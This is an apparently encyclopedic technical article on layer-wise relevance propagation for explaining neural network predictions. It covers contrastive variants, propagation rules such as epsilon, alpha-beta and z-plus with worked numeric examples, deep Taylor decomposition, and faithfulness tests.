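# Layer-wise relevance propagation and its contrastive variants

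## What a relevance map shows and what a contrastive question asks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network, such as its score for "zebra" on one photograph. LRP passes that score backward through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it, called the pixel's relevance. Together, these shares form a relevance map, usually drawn as a heatmap over the photograph. Contrastive variants of LRP change what they pass backward, so that the map helps explain why the network ranked zebra above another class, such as elephant.

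Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) because image classifiers gave users a label without showing where in the image the evidence for it lay. The method works on an already trained classifier and needs no pixel-by-pixel labels. The meaning of its maps depends on the score that LRP starts from and what that score represents.

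### The classifier and its scores

A neural network of the kind LRP was first meant for consists of layers of simple units. The units of the first layer hold the input, for instance the brightness values of a photograph. Every later unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by weights, which training fixes, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

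$$a_k = \max\left(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ in the layer below, $w_{ik}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $k$, and $b_k$ is the bias. For any one photograph, some units are off and the rest output plain weighted sums. But different photographs turn off different units, so no single set of weights describes the whole network.

The last layer has one unit per class and no ReLU. Its outputs are the logits: one score per class, each of which can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities the network applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

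$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

The class probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A user can therefore infer very little from a zebra logit of 6 alone. The prediction is zebra if the elephant logit is 2.5, but elephant if it is 9.

LRP usually starts from a logit. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, for example, removes any final softmax and starts LRP from the model's output. LRP propagates the logit of one class, called the target class, backward through the network. Any class can be the target, so the same network can produce a zebra map, an elephant map, and a map for every other class from the same photograph.

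### Dividing one number among the inputs

This kind of exercise is called attribution. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define it narrowly as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each input feature. They distinguish it from explanation, a wider category that also includes examples, rules and counterfactuals. LRP is one of dozens of attribution methods. Bach and colleagues wanted its relevance values to add up to the score, a property called conservation. They also wanted positive relevance to indicate evidence for the class and negative relevance to indicate evidence against it.

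Both demands are easy to meet in a linear model. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses the example $f(x) = \sum_p w_p x_p$. The relevance of feature $p$ is the term it adds to the sum, $w_p x_p$. The gradient, meaning the effect of a small change in the feature, is $w_p$, which doesn't include the feature's actual value. Sensitivity analysis, the older way of making heatmaps, takes the square or absolute value of this gradient.

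An invented classifier with two classes, four yes-or-no features and no bias illustrates the gap. The photograph shows a zebra standing in grass.

| Feature | Value | Zebra weight | Elephant weight | Relevance for zebra | Relevance for elephant | Zebra minus elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Four legs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
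| Trunk | 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum (the logit) | | | | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The trunk has the largest weight in the elephant column, so the elephant logit is more sensitive to a trunk than to anything else, but the trunk's relevance is zero because the photograph has no trunk. Samek and colleagues show the same thing on a real network with a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis highlighted stretches of empty street, where a motorbike-like shape would have raised the score, while the LRP map kept to scooter-like structures that were actually there. This is a single picture, and several of the people who chose it also developed LRP, but it illustrates that a gradient describes what would change the score, while relevance accounts for the score the photograph got.

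In the linear case, a feature's relevance also equals the drop in score from setting that feature to zero. This equality does not hold in deep networks, where the effect of one feature depends on the others, and Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects.

Conservation also doesn't determine how to divide the score. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample, again with a linear classifier, in which each term receives a share of the score proportional to its absolute size. The shares add up to the correct total, but in the elephant column above, stripes would receive about +0.56 of the 2.5 points as evidence for an elephant, although their weight is negative. Much of a map's meaning therefore comes from the propagation rule, the formula by which each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it. The choice of attribution method matters at least as much.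 Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Why zebra rather than elephant

A user may want to know why the network ranked zebra above elephant. Philosophers studied questions of this form long before relevance maps existed. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause, then considers how people often ask why one thing happened rather than another. He called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Under his Difference Condition, a good answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil's history.

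Lipton's examples show why the cited cause must have no counterpart in the foil's case. In his later paper *Making a Difference*, Smith contracts paresis (a late effect of syphilis) and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis only if Jones did not have syphilis too. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser test, which requires only a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, he explained why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing the invitation from Monash. Lipton replied that this invitation would pass the test even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, but it would then not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

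The four legs in the table are like the invitation that both universities sent, because they add 2 points to both the zebra logit and the elephant logit. They are part of the answer to "why zebra?" but not to "why zebra rather than elephant?". Grass supports zebra, but it supports elephant more, so it counts against zebra in the comparison. The stripes alone would give zebra a lead of 4 points, and the grass cuts it to 3.5. The class that zebra is compared with is called the contrast class, and changing it changes the answer. For example, stripes would explain very little if the question were "why zebra rather than tiger?".

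Lipton admits that his account works well only when there are two actual cases to compare, like Smith and Jones. When we ask why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is no second thermometer to compare. A classifier is an easier case, even with one photograph and one label, because it also computes the elephant logit from the same features of that photograph, and we can inspect both sums. Lipton also left open what to do when several differences have opposite effects. With numbers, we can keep them all in the answer, such as stripes at +4 and grass at −0.5.

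Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this literature to the attention of people who build explanation methods. His survey draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and its main finding is that people ask why P happened rather than Q, often without saying what Q is. In his example, a program that sorts arthropods labels an animal a fly rather than a beetle. The animal's five eyes explain the label, because beetles have two in his simplified table, but its six legs do not, because beetles also have six. Miller also objects that much of the work he reviewed answers contrastive questions with two complete explanations, one for each case, and leaves the person to find the difference, as happens when a zebra map is printed beside an elephant map.

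How general the finding is is still disputed. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every question has a hidden foil; they think people also ask plain questions because they are curious how a fact came about. Someone who only wants to know what produced the zebra logit, for example, doesn't need a contrast. In *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, Shan describes some philosophers who hold that all scientific explanation is contrastive, others who hold that none of it is, and a further view that the dispute is only about words.

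One argument for contrast in classifiers does not depend on what people want. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that raising a feature's weight by the same amount for every class changes no prediction. Adding 10 to both leg weights in the table raises the logits to 16 and 12.5, but the lead is still 3.5 and the probability of zebra is still about 97 percent. Yet the legs now have a relevance of 12 for zebra, four times that of the stripes, and would dominate the heatmap. The last column does not change. This seems a stronger reason for contrast than the psychological one, at least when the goal is to explain the network's choice of class.

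Ordinary LRP also makes an implicit comparison. Samek and colleagues write that a decomposition explains why the function reached its value rather than zero. Bach and colleagues designed the method for classifiers with a threshold at zero, where a positive score means the class is present and zero is the point of greatest uncertainty, so it makes sense to ask why a score is 6 rather than 0. A logit that feeds a softmax has no such threshold.

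Wang and Wang give an example from a trained network. The network classified a photograph of a black-footed albatross, assigning a probability of 0.731 to northern fulmar, a similar seabird, and 0.221 to albatross. They made maps for both classes with Grad-CAM, which builds coarse heatmaps from a network's internal activations and gradients, and both maps highlighted the bird. They then blurred the pixels that counted against albatross in the albatross map. This should have raised the albatross probability or at least left it unchanged, but the probability fell below 0.05. The area left unblurred was mostly bird, and the bird was stronger evidence for fulmar than for albatross. Wang and Wang picked this one image to introduce their own method, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

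### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most people will think a relevance map is correct if it highlights only a zebra's stripes, but their judgement doesn't show that the network used the stripes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's prediction. If the network recognised the zebra by the grass, a map of the grass would be faithful even though it looks wrong, and a plausible map of the stripes would be misleading. Contrastive maps can also mislead because two maps that differ look more informative than two that match, whether or not the difference comes from the network.

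Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also rule out human-made answer keys, because an explanation should hold for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Nor does an improvement in users' performance show that explanations are faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer.

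One advantage of a heatmap is that researchers can test its claim about which parts of the input matter. They remove the parts with the highest relevance and record what happens to the output. But a list of separate scores makes full sense only if the parts contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. It holds exactly in the table above but only roughly, if at all, in a deep network, so researchers should expect some mismatch between any map and the network. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than label it faithful or unfaithful. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes them as assessing faithfulness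 through proxies, whose conclusions can differ between tasks or models.

### From image classifiers to transformers

Bach and colleagues published LRP in July 2015. By the end of 2016, Montavon and colleagues had derived one of its propagation rules from a mathematical approximation called deep Taylor decomposition, and Zhang and colleagues had arrived at an equivalent rule in a method called excitation backprop. The first contrastive version considered here, Contrastive LRP (CLRP), subtracts a second relevance map from the target's. Gu and colleagues proposed it in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. In 2019, Iwana and colleagues published SGLRP, which brings the softmax into the starting point. In 2022, Wang and Wang proposed a contrast that weights the other classes,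 and Ali and colleagues adapted LRP to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with rules now called CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, another set of rules for transformers, in 2024.

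## How relevance is passed backward through the layers

LRP gives the target class its logit as relevance and every other class zero, then moves down one layer at a time. Suppose that unit $j$ holds relevance $R_j$. In the forward pass, each unit $i$ in the layer below contributed $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to the sum inside $j$. The simplest rule divides $R_j$ in proportion to these contributions, and each lower unit adds up what it receives from all the units above it:

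$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

This is the basic rule, or LRP-0. For each $j$ the fractions add up to 1, so a unit passes back as much relevance as it received and the total stays the same in every layer. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) describes the step as a set of messages in which unit $j$ sends each of its inputs a fraction of $R_j$, and an input's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives. The other propagation rules use the same scheme with different fractions.

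A small network with three inputs, two hidden units, three classes and no biases is enough to compare them:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3)$$

$$A = 2h_1 + h_2, \qquad B = h_1 + h_2, \qquad C = h_2$$

For the input $x = (2, 1, 1)$, both hidden units output 3, and the logits are 9 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C.

The explanation of A starts from its logit, 9. Hidden unit $h_1$ contributed 6 of this and $h_2$ contributed 3, so those are their relevances. The three inputs contributed 2, 2 and −1 to $h_1$, which add up to 3, so its relevance of 6 is split in proportion into 4, 4 and −2. They contributed 2, −1 and 2 to $h_2$, which also add up to 3, so its relevance of 3 is split into 2, −1 and 2. Adding the two lists gives the map (6, 3, 0) for A. The same steps give (4, 1, 1) for B and (2, −1, 2) for C, and each map adds up to its logit.

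The network uses $x_3$ even though the map for A gives it zero. This input takes 2 points away from A through $h_1$ and adds 2 points through $h_2$, so its contributions cancel.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

In a network of ReLU units, LRP-0 gives the same map as the much simpler method of multiplying each input's value by the gradient of the logit with respect to that input. The gradient of A is (3, 3, 0), and multiplying it by the input values (2, 1, 1) gives (6, 3, 0) again.

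The proof goes down the network layer by layer. Suppose that in some layer every unit's relevance equals its output times the gradient of the logit with respect to that output, so $R_j = a_j g_j$. This is true of the last hidden layer, because the logit is a weighted sum of its outputs. An active ReLU outputs its sum unchanged, so the denominator in LRP-0 equals $a_j$ and cancels:

$$R_i = \sum_{j \text{ active}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_{j \text{ active}} w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i g_i$$

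Inactive units hold no relevance and pass no gradient. The equality therefore holds one layer further down, and so on to the input.

Sarpong and Commey list this match for ReLU networks without biases. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove a version that also covers biases and max-pooling. They treat each bias as an extra input with a constant value of 1.

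The equality means that LRP-0 shares the gradient's instability. A unit that receives contributions of 5 and −4.9 outputs only 0.1, but it passes down relevance in proportion to 5 and −4.9. A tiny change in the image can switch the unit off, and then both large amounts of relevance vanish even though the logit has barely changed. Gibaru and Nyiri tested for this in VGG-16, a standard convolutional image classifier, by adding imperceptible noise to 40 photographs. The noise changed the LRP-0 map by a median of only 1.5 percent, though it changed the maps from three other rules by about 0.1 percent or less. Half of the relevance in the LRP-0 map was negative, with the sign alternating from pixel to pixel, which is a worse problem for anyone who wants to look at the map.

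### Epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus

According to Binder and colleagues, the original LRP paper already offered two alternatives, now known as the epsilon rule and the alpha-beta rule. The epsilon rule adds a constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} z_{i'j}$$

The constant has little effect on a large sum but a large effect on a sum near zero. If the unit with contributions 5 and −4.9 holds relevance 0.1, LRP-0 sends down 5 and −4.9, while the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 1$ sends down about 0.45 and −0.45. The rule therefore shrinks the relevance values sent down by units whose inputs nearly cancel. However, it doesn't conserve total relevance, because the constant absorbs some at every unit. In the small network, where both hidden sums are 3, setting $\epsilon = 1$ for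 the step from the hidden units to the inputs loses a quarter of the total, so the map for A adds up to 6.75 instead of 9.

The gamma rule keeps the total relevance the same but gives positive weights more influence over how it is divided. It replaces each weight $w$ by $w + \gamma \max(0, w)$ and then divides relevance as LRP-0 does. With $\gamma = 1$, every positive weight is doubled, and the map for A becomes (5.14, 3, 0.86). A very large $\gamma$ leaves negative weights with almost no influence. The user has to pick a value in between, and no value is obviously right. The rule makes sense only if the lower units' outputs are zero or positive, because increasing a positive weight on a negative output would strengthen a negative contribution.

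The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. Writing $z^+$ for the positive contributions and $z^-$ for the sizes of the negative ones, it sets

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

A common choice is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. The 6 points of $h_1$ then become 6, 6 and −6, the 3 points of $h_2$ become 3, −3 and 3, and the map for A is (9, 3, −3). The user controls how much negative evidence appears in the map, but the amount no longer depends on the strength of that evidence. If $x_3$ had lowered the sum in $h_1$ by 0.01 instead of 1, $h_1$ would have held 7.98 points, and $x_3$, still the only negative contribution, would have received −7.98 instead of −6, even though its evidence against A was much weaker.

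The conservation argument also has a gap, which Gibaru and Nyiri say the literature leaves implicit. Setting $\alpha - \beta = 1$ preserves the total only at units that have contributions of both signs. Logit A has two positive contributions and no negative one, so the formula multiplies its 9 points by 2 and subtracts nothing. The inputs receive (18, 6, −6), which sums to 18. When a unit's contributions all have the same sign, Gibaru and Nyiri give them all of the unit's relevance, which restores the total of 9.

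Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions and ignores the rest. The map for A becomes (4.5, 3, 1.5). As long as the logit is positive, a z-plus map has no negative values. The rule therefore discards evidence against the class. Input $x_2$ lowers logit C by 1, but the z-plus map for C gives it zero. Losing this evidence also makes the maps of different classes more alike.

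The table shows the maps and uses the repaired alpha-beta rule. Its last row uses the bounded rule, which is meant for the pixel layer, with inputs allowed to range from 0 to 2.

| Rule | Map for A (logit 9) | Map for B (logit 6) | Map for C (logit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (6, 3, 0) | (4, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 2) |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ | (4.5, 2.25, 0) | (3, 0.75, 0.75) | (1.5, −0.75, 1.5) |
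| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (5.14, 3, 0.86) | (3.43, 1.29, 1.29) | (1.71, −0.43, 1.71) |
| Alpha-beta, 2 and 1 | (9, 3, −3) | (6, 0, 0) | (3, −3, 3) |
| Z-plus | (4.5, 3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0, 1.5) |
| Bounded | (3.6, 3, 2.4) | (2.4, 1.8, 1.8) | (1.2, 0.6, 1.2) |

The relevance scores in every row except epsilon add up to the logits. The rows still differ in basic ways, such as whether $x_3$ counts for A, against it, or neither.

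In a ReLU network, z-plus can always pass relevance backward, because a unit with a positive output must have received at least one positive contribution. Newer architectures break this guarantee. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional classifier from 2022, uses an activation function that can output negative numbers, and it repeatedly adds a block's output to its input. If both terms of such a sum are negative, z-plus finds no positive contribution and the relevance disappears. Gibaru and Nyiri measured a median loss of 45 percent of the logit on 200 photographs. The same repair as before, sending all the relevance to contributions of the sign that is present, restores the total. Anyone who carries z-plus over from an older network should therefore at least check that the map still sums to the logit.

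LRP-0 is also no longer equivalent to gradient times input in ConvNeXt-Tiny. Maps from the two methods had a rank correlation of only 0.12, because the proof of their equivalence relies on a cancellation that requires units to output their summed input unchanged.

### The pixel layer

Pixels need separate treatment because zero has no special meaning for them, whereas it means a hidden ReLU unit is off. A black pixel with value zero can be evidence of a stripe, for instance, but every rule so far gives it no relevance because its contribution is zero times a weight. Preprocessing can also make pixel values negative.

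The bounded rule measures each pixel against the limits of its range. If $l_i$ is the lowest value that the pixel can take and $u_i$ the highest, the rule divides relevance in proportion to

$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i \max(0, w_{ij}) - u_i \min(0, w_{ij})$$

For a positive weight, this is the weight times the pixel's distance from its lowest value. For a negative weight, it is the size of the weight times the pixel's distance from its highest value. The result is never negative. In the last row of the table, $x_2$ gets 0.6 points for C even though it lowers C's logit, because it would have lowered the logit more at its highest value of 2. A reader who doesn't know this convention will think 0.6 means that $x_2$ raises the logit.

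### Biases, pooling and normalisation

Real networks have biases, whose contributions don't come from any pixel. Suppose that $h_1$ has a bias of 3, which raises its output to 6 and logit A to 15. If LRP-0 treats the bias as one more contribution, the bias gets 6 points of relevance and the inputs get (6, 3, 0), so the visible map adds up to 9 while the logit is 15. If LRP-0 leaves the bias out of the denominator, the inputs get (10, 7, −2), which adds up to 15 but wrongly credits them with the bias's 6 points.

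In a large network, biases can absorb much of the relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri counted every bias as an input and measured the relevance assigned to the biases for 200 photographs in VGG-16. On average, the biases received 92 percent of the logit under LRP-0, 16 percent under z-plus, and 32 percent under alpha-beta with alpha = 2 and beta = 1. All these maps conserve relevance exactly when the biases are included, but under LRP-0 the pixels together account for only 8 percent of the logit. Much of the positive relevance on the pixels cancels against negative relevance nearby.

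Max-pooling layers are simpler. They keep only the largest value in each small window, and Gibaru and Nyiri send all of the window's relevance to the unit with that value. A small change in the image can therefore move all of that relevance to a neighbouring unit. The faint noise in their experiment changed which unit had the largest value in 2,785 windows and switched 176 of the 13.6 million ReLU units on or off. No choice of propagation rule prevents the jumps in relevance at the pooling windows.

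Batch normalisation rescales a unit's sum during training to keep the network stable. In a trained network it subtracts a fixed mean $m$, divides by a fixed spread $s$, multiplies by a factor $g$ and adds a constant $c$. All of these steps are linear, so they merge into the layer before:

$$w' = \frac{g\,w}{s}, \qquad b' = \frac{g\,(b - m)}{s} + c$$

The merged network computes the same outputs as the original, and LRP-0 gives the same map for both, but z-plus does not. Suppose the normalisation step multiplies the sum of 3 in $h_1$ by −1 and adds 5, which gives 2. As a separate layer, it has one negative contribution, −3, and one positive constant, so z-plus assigns all the relevance to the constant and none to the inputs. After merging, $x_3$ contributes +1 and receives a sixth of the relevance. Merging first prevents the map from depending on whether the programmer implemented normalisation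 as a separate layer.

Some older networks have a different layer, local renormalisation, that does not merge, because it divides each unit by a quantity that depends on the current outputs of its neighbours:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^c}$$

One can ignore the division and pass all the relevance straight to $x_k$. Binder and colleagues instead approximated the layer by its slope at the actual input, which gives the neighbours that suppressed $x_k$ relevance of the opposite sign, in proportion to the square of their output. They compared the two methods by replacing pixels with random colours, most relevant first, and measuring how quickly the score fell. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the approximation clearly helped the epsilon rule with constants of 0.01 and 1. The results were about equal or slightly worse for the epsilon rule with a constant of 100 and for the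 alpha-beta and z-plus rules.

### Using different rules at different depths

Conservation applies to each step separately, so different layers can use different rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* combines two rules in networks that classify microscope images of tissue. It uses the epsilon rule with a constant of 1 in the final, fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below.

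Using the epsilon rule at the final layer and a rule that separates the signs in lower layers makes sense given the drawbacks of each. The classes differ at the final layer, so negative weights should keep their size there, which the epsilon rule allows. Further down, the instability of LRP-0 adds up over many layers, and separating positive from negative contributions gives a less noisy map. Whether this mixture matches the network better still has to be tested empirically.

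Experiments comparing single rules have produced conflicting results. When Binder and colleagues ranked five settings on ImageNet and on MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs, epsilon with a constant of 1 came first and z-plus last. Gibaru and Nyiri found nearly the reverse on VGG-16. Z-plus scored 0.431 on their removal test, where higher is better, while LRP-0 scored 0.053 and a random map about zero. The studies used different networks, and LRP-0 is not the same as epsilon with a constant of 1, but the difference in tests probably explains much of the conflict. Binder and colleagues replaced pixels one by one, while Gibaru and Nyiri blurred patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ranked by their summed relevance. LRP-0 produces alternating signs, which cancel in such a sum. A claim that one rule is more faithful than another therefore has to state which test was used.

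### Deep Taylor decomposition

So far the case for each rule has been that its maps have agreeable properties. Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a deeper justification. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near some point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. For a single ReLU unit, one looks for a root point, a set of inputs $\tilde{a}$ at which the unit's output just reaches zero. Between the root point and the actual input the unit is a plain weighted sum, so the expansion is exact:

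$$a_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,(a_i - \tilde{a}_i)$$

Each term is one input's share. The method then repeats the exercise for the units of the next layer down.

The choice of root point determines the rule. For $h_1$, with inputs (2, 1, 1) and output 3, moving all the inputs to zero gives shares of 2, 2 and −1, which is LRP-0. Shrinking only $x_1$ and $x_2$, the inputs with positive weights, until the output is zero gives the root point (0.5, 0.25, 1) and shares of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which is z-plus. Moving each input toward the end of its range that lowers the output, again until the output is zero, gives the root point (0.8, 0.4, 1.6) and the bounded rule. The same idea therefore yields several rules, including the bounded rule, which would be hard to guess otherwise.

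The idea permits too many rules, because any division of the output among inputs with nonzero weights corresponds to some root point. For example, if $x_3$ rises from 1 to 4 and the other two inputs stay the same, the output of $h_1$ is again zero, but all 3 points now go to $x_3$, the only input that counts against $h_1$. Requiring root points to be possible inputs rules out $x_3 = 4$ if the range ends at 2, but the root points for LRP-0, z-plus and the bounded rule all meet that requirement. The expansion therefore can't determine which of the three is right. Choosing one requires an argument for its root point, which is much the same as arguing for the rule.

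In the paper that proposed CLRP, Gu and colleagues raised a different objection, about repeating the expansion at each layer. Deep Taylor decomposition expands a unit's relevance as if it were the unit's output, which assumes that the two are equal at every layer. A constant factor between them would be harmless. At the top of the small network the factor is constant, since the relevance of $h_1$ for A is always twice its output if LRP starts from the logit. One layer down, under z-plus, it is not. The relevance of $x_1$ is 2.25 times its value at the input (2, 1, 1), but if $x_3$ rises to 2 the factor drops to about 1.83, although $x_1$ hasn't changed and both hidden units are still on. In a deeper network, the next expansion would treat this factor as fixed. For LRP-0 the factor is the gradient, which stays constant until some ReLU switches, so the objection applies most strongly to z-plus,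 the rule that the theory was supposed to support.

The derivation therefore adds little reason to trust z-plus maps. They may still be accurate, but this has to be tested against the network.

### Conservation as a constraint

Work from 2026 has looked for firmer ground. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, start from walks, paths through the network that pick one unit in each layer. Under LRP-0 the six walks from the inputs to A carry these amounts:

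| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Relevance of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| $x_2$ | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| $x_3$ | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relevance of the hidden unit | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Dividing by 9 makes the values of the walks add up to 1, like probabilities, except that some are negative. The relevance of any group of units is then the sum of the values of the walks that pass through it, and units in different layers can be compared.

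This works as it stands only if the fractions that each unit passes down add up to 1. Xiong and colleagues classify the rules by whether they meet this normalisation condition. The gamma rule meets it. An alpha-beta rule with $\beta$ different from $\alpha - 1$ meets only a weaker condition, that the fractions add up to the same constant at every unit, so only the scale of the map changes. Gibaru and Nyiri's argument implies that the weaker condition also requires contributions of both signs at every unit. The epsilon rule meets neither condition, because units with small sums lose a larger fraction of their relevance than units with large sums.

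The framework can still include a rule that doesn't conserve relevance by rescaling each unit's fractions to add up to 1. For LRP-epsilon, though, rescaling cancels the constant and gives LRP-0 again. This removes the damping that made epsilon useful, because the damping is the failure to conserve relevance.

Xiong and colleagues compared their joint relevance of groups of hidden units with the change in output when they removed those units. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation for pairs of layers was 0.95, compared with 0.46 for the sum of ordinary LRP relevances. The comparison slightly favors the new measure, because ordinary LRP was never meant to measure how units in different layers act together. For three layers, the new measure's correlation fell to 0.45.

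*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the familiar rules from game theory. Two players move backward through the network from the output. At each unit, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop or continue, and a negative weight on the path passes the turn to the opponent. When both players follow their best strategies, each input has two totals of weighted traffic, one for each player's turn. In one version of the game, the difference between these totals is the gradient. For $x_3$ and logit A, both totals are 2, so the separate totals show the conflict that the zero in the LRP-0 map hides.

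A second version rewards the players for spreading their moves over several routes, with a temperature parameter setting the strength of the reward. At a temperature of 1, it matches the alpha-beta rule exactly on ReLU networks, for every choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Deep Taylor decomposition had covered only the z-plus case. Lower temperatures concentrate relevance on the strongest routes, which yields new rules. The game also makes it possible to compare whole backward calculations instead of only the final heatmaps. When the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, the distance between the routes before and after revealed the change even where the heatmaps still looked alike.

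Gibaru and Nyiri take conservation as a constraint and ask which flow of relevance satisfies it while staying as close as possible to a reference, a set of proportions read off the forward pass. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of proportions agree. If the reference is the signed contributions, the unique answer is LRP-0. If it is the positive contributions, the answer is z-plus, and a weighted mixture gives the alpha-beta rule. The smallest distance is always zero, so the closest flow copies the proportions of its reference. Their theorem therefore describes the rules, but choosing among them still requires choosing a reference. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem neither determines that choice nor guarantees a faithful map.

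The theory does provide a way to construct new rules, with mixed results so far. Sinkhorn relevance propagation, one such rule, compares the flow with the reference for each connection instead of each unit. On VGG-16 it took 22 seconds per image, against 0.16 for z-plus, and scored lower on the removal test, at 0.329. It also produces different results for two networks that compute the same function but scale their hidden units differently. Another rule sends a larger share of a unit's relevance to positive contributions when the unit is more active. The rest goes to negative contributions, still with a positive sign. This rule did slightly worse than z-plus on VGG-16, with 0.419 against 0.431. On ConvNeXt-Tiny it scored 0.249, the best of the rules tested, against 0.216 for the repaired z-plus rule.

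## How a relevance map is tested against the network

A relevance map implies how the network's output will respond to changes in the input. If input $x_1$ is assigned 6 of the 9 points of logit A, removing $x_1$ should lower the logit by about 6. Most faithfulness tests check such predictions by changing the input and running the network again. A few tests keep the input fixed, randomise the network's weights and check whether the map changes too.

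### Removing inputs one at a time

The simplest test uses the leave-one-out score, which is the change in an output when a single input is missing. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write it as

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $f$ is the output and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. In the small network used above to compare propagation rules, with input (2, 1, 1), removing a feature can mean setting it to zero. The table gives the three logits after every possible removal, and the total relevance for A that LRP-0 and z-plus assign to the removed inputs.

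| Removed | A | B | C | Drop in A | LRP-0 total | Z-plus total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $x_3$ | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

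Removing the inputs one at a time lowers A by 6, 3 and 0, which are exactly the relevances LRP-0 assigns. Both hidden units stay active after each removal, so the drops in A match the relevances as they would in a linear model. Z-plus assigns 1.5 points to $x_3$, although removing $x_3$ leaves A unchanged.

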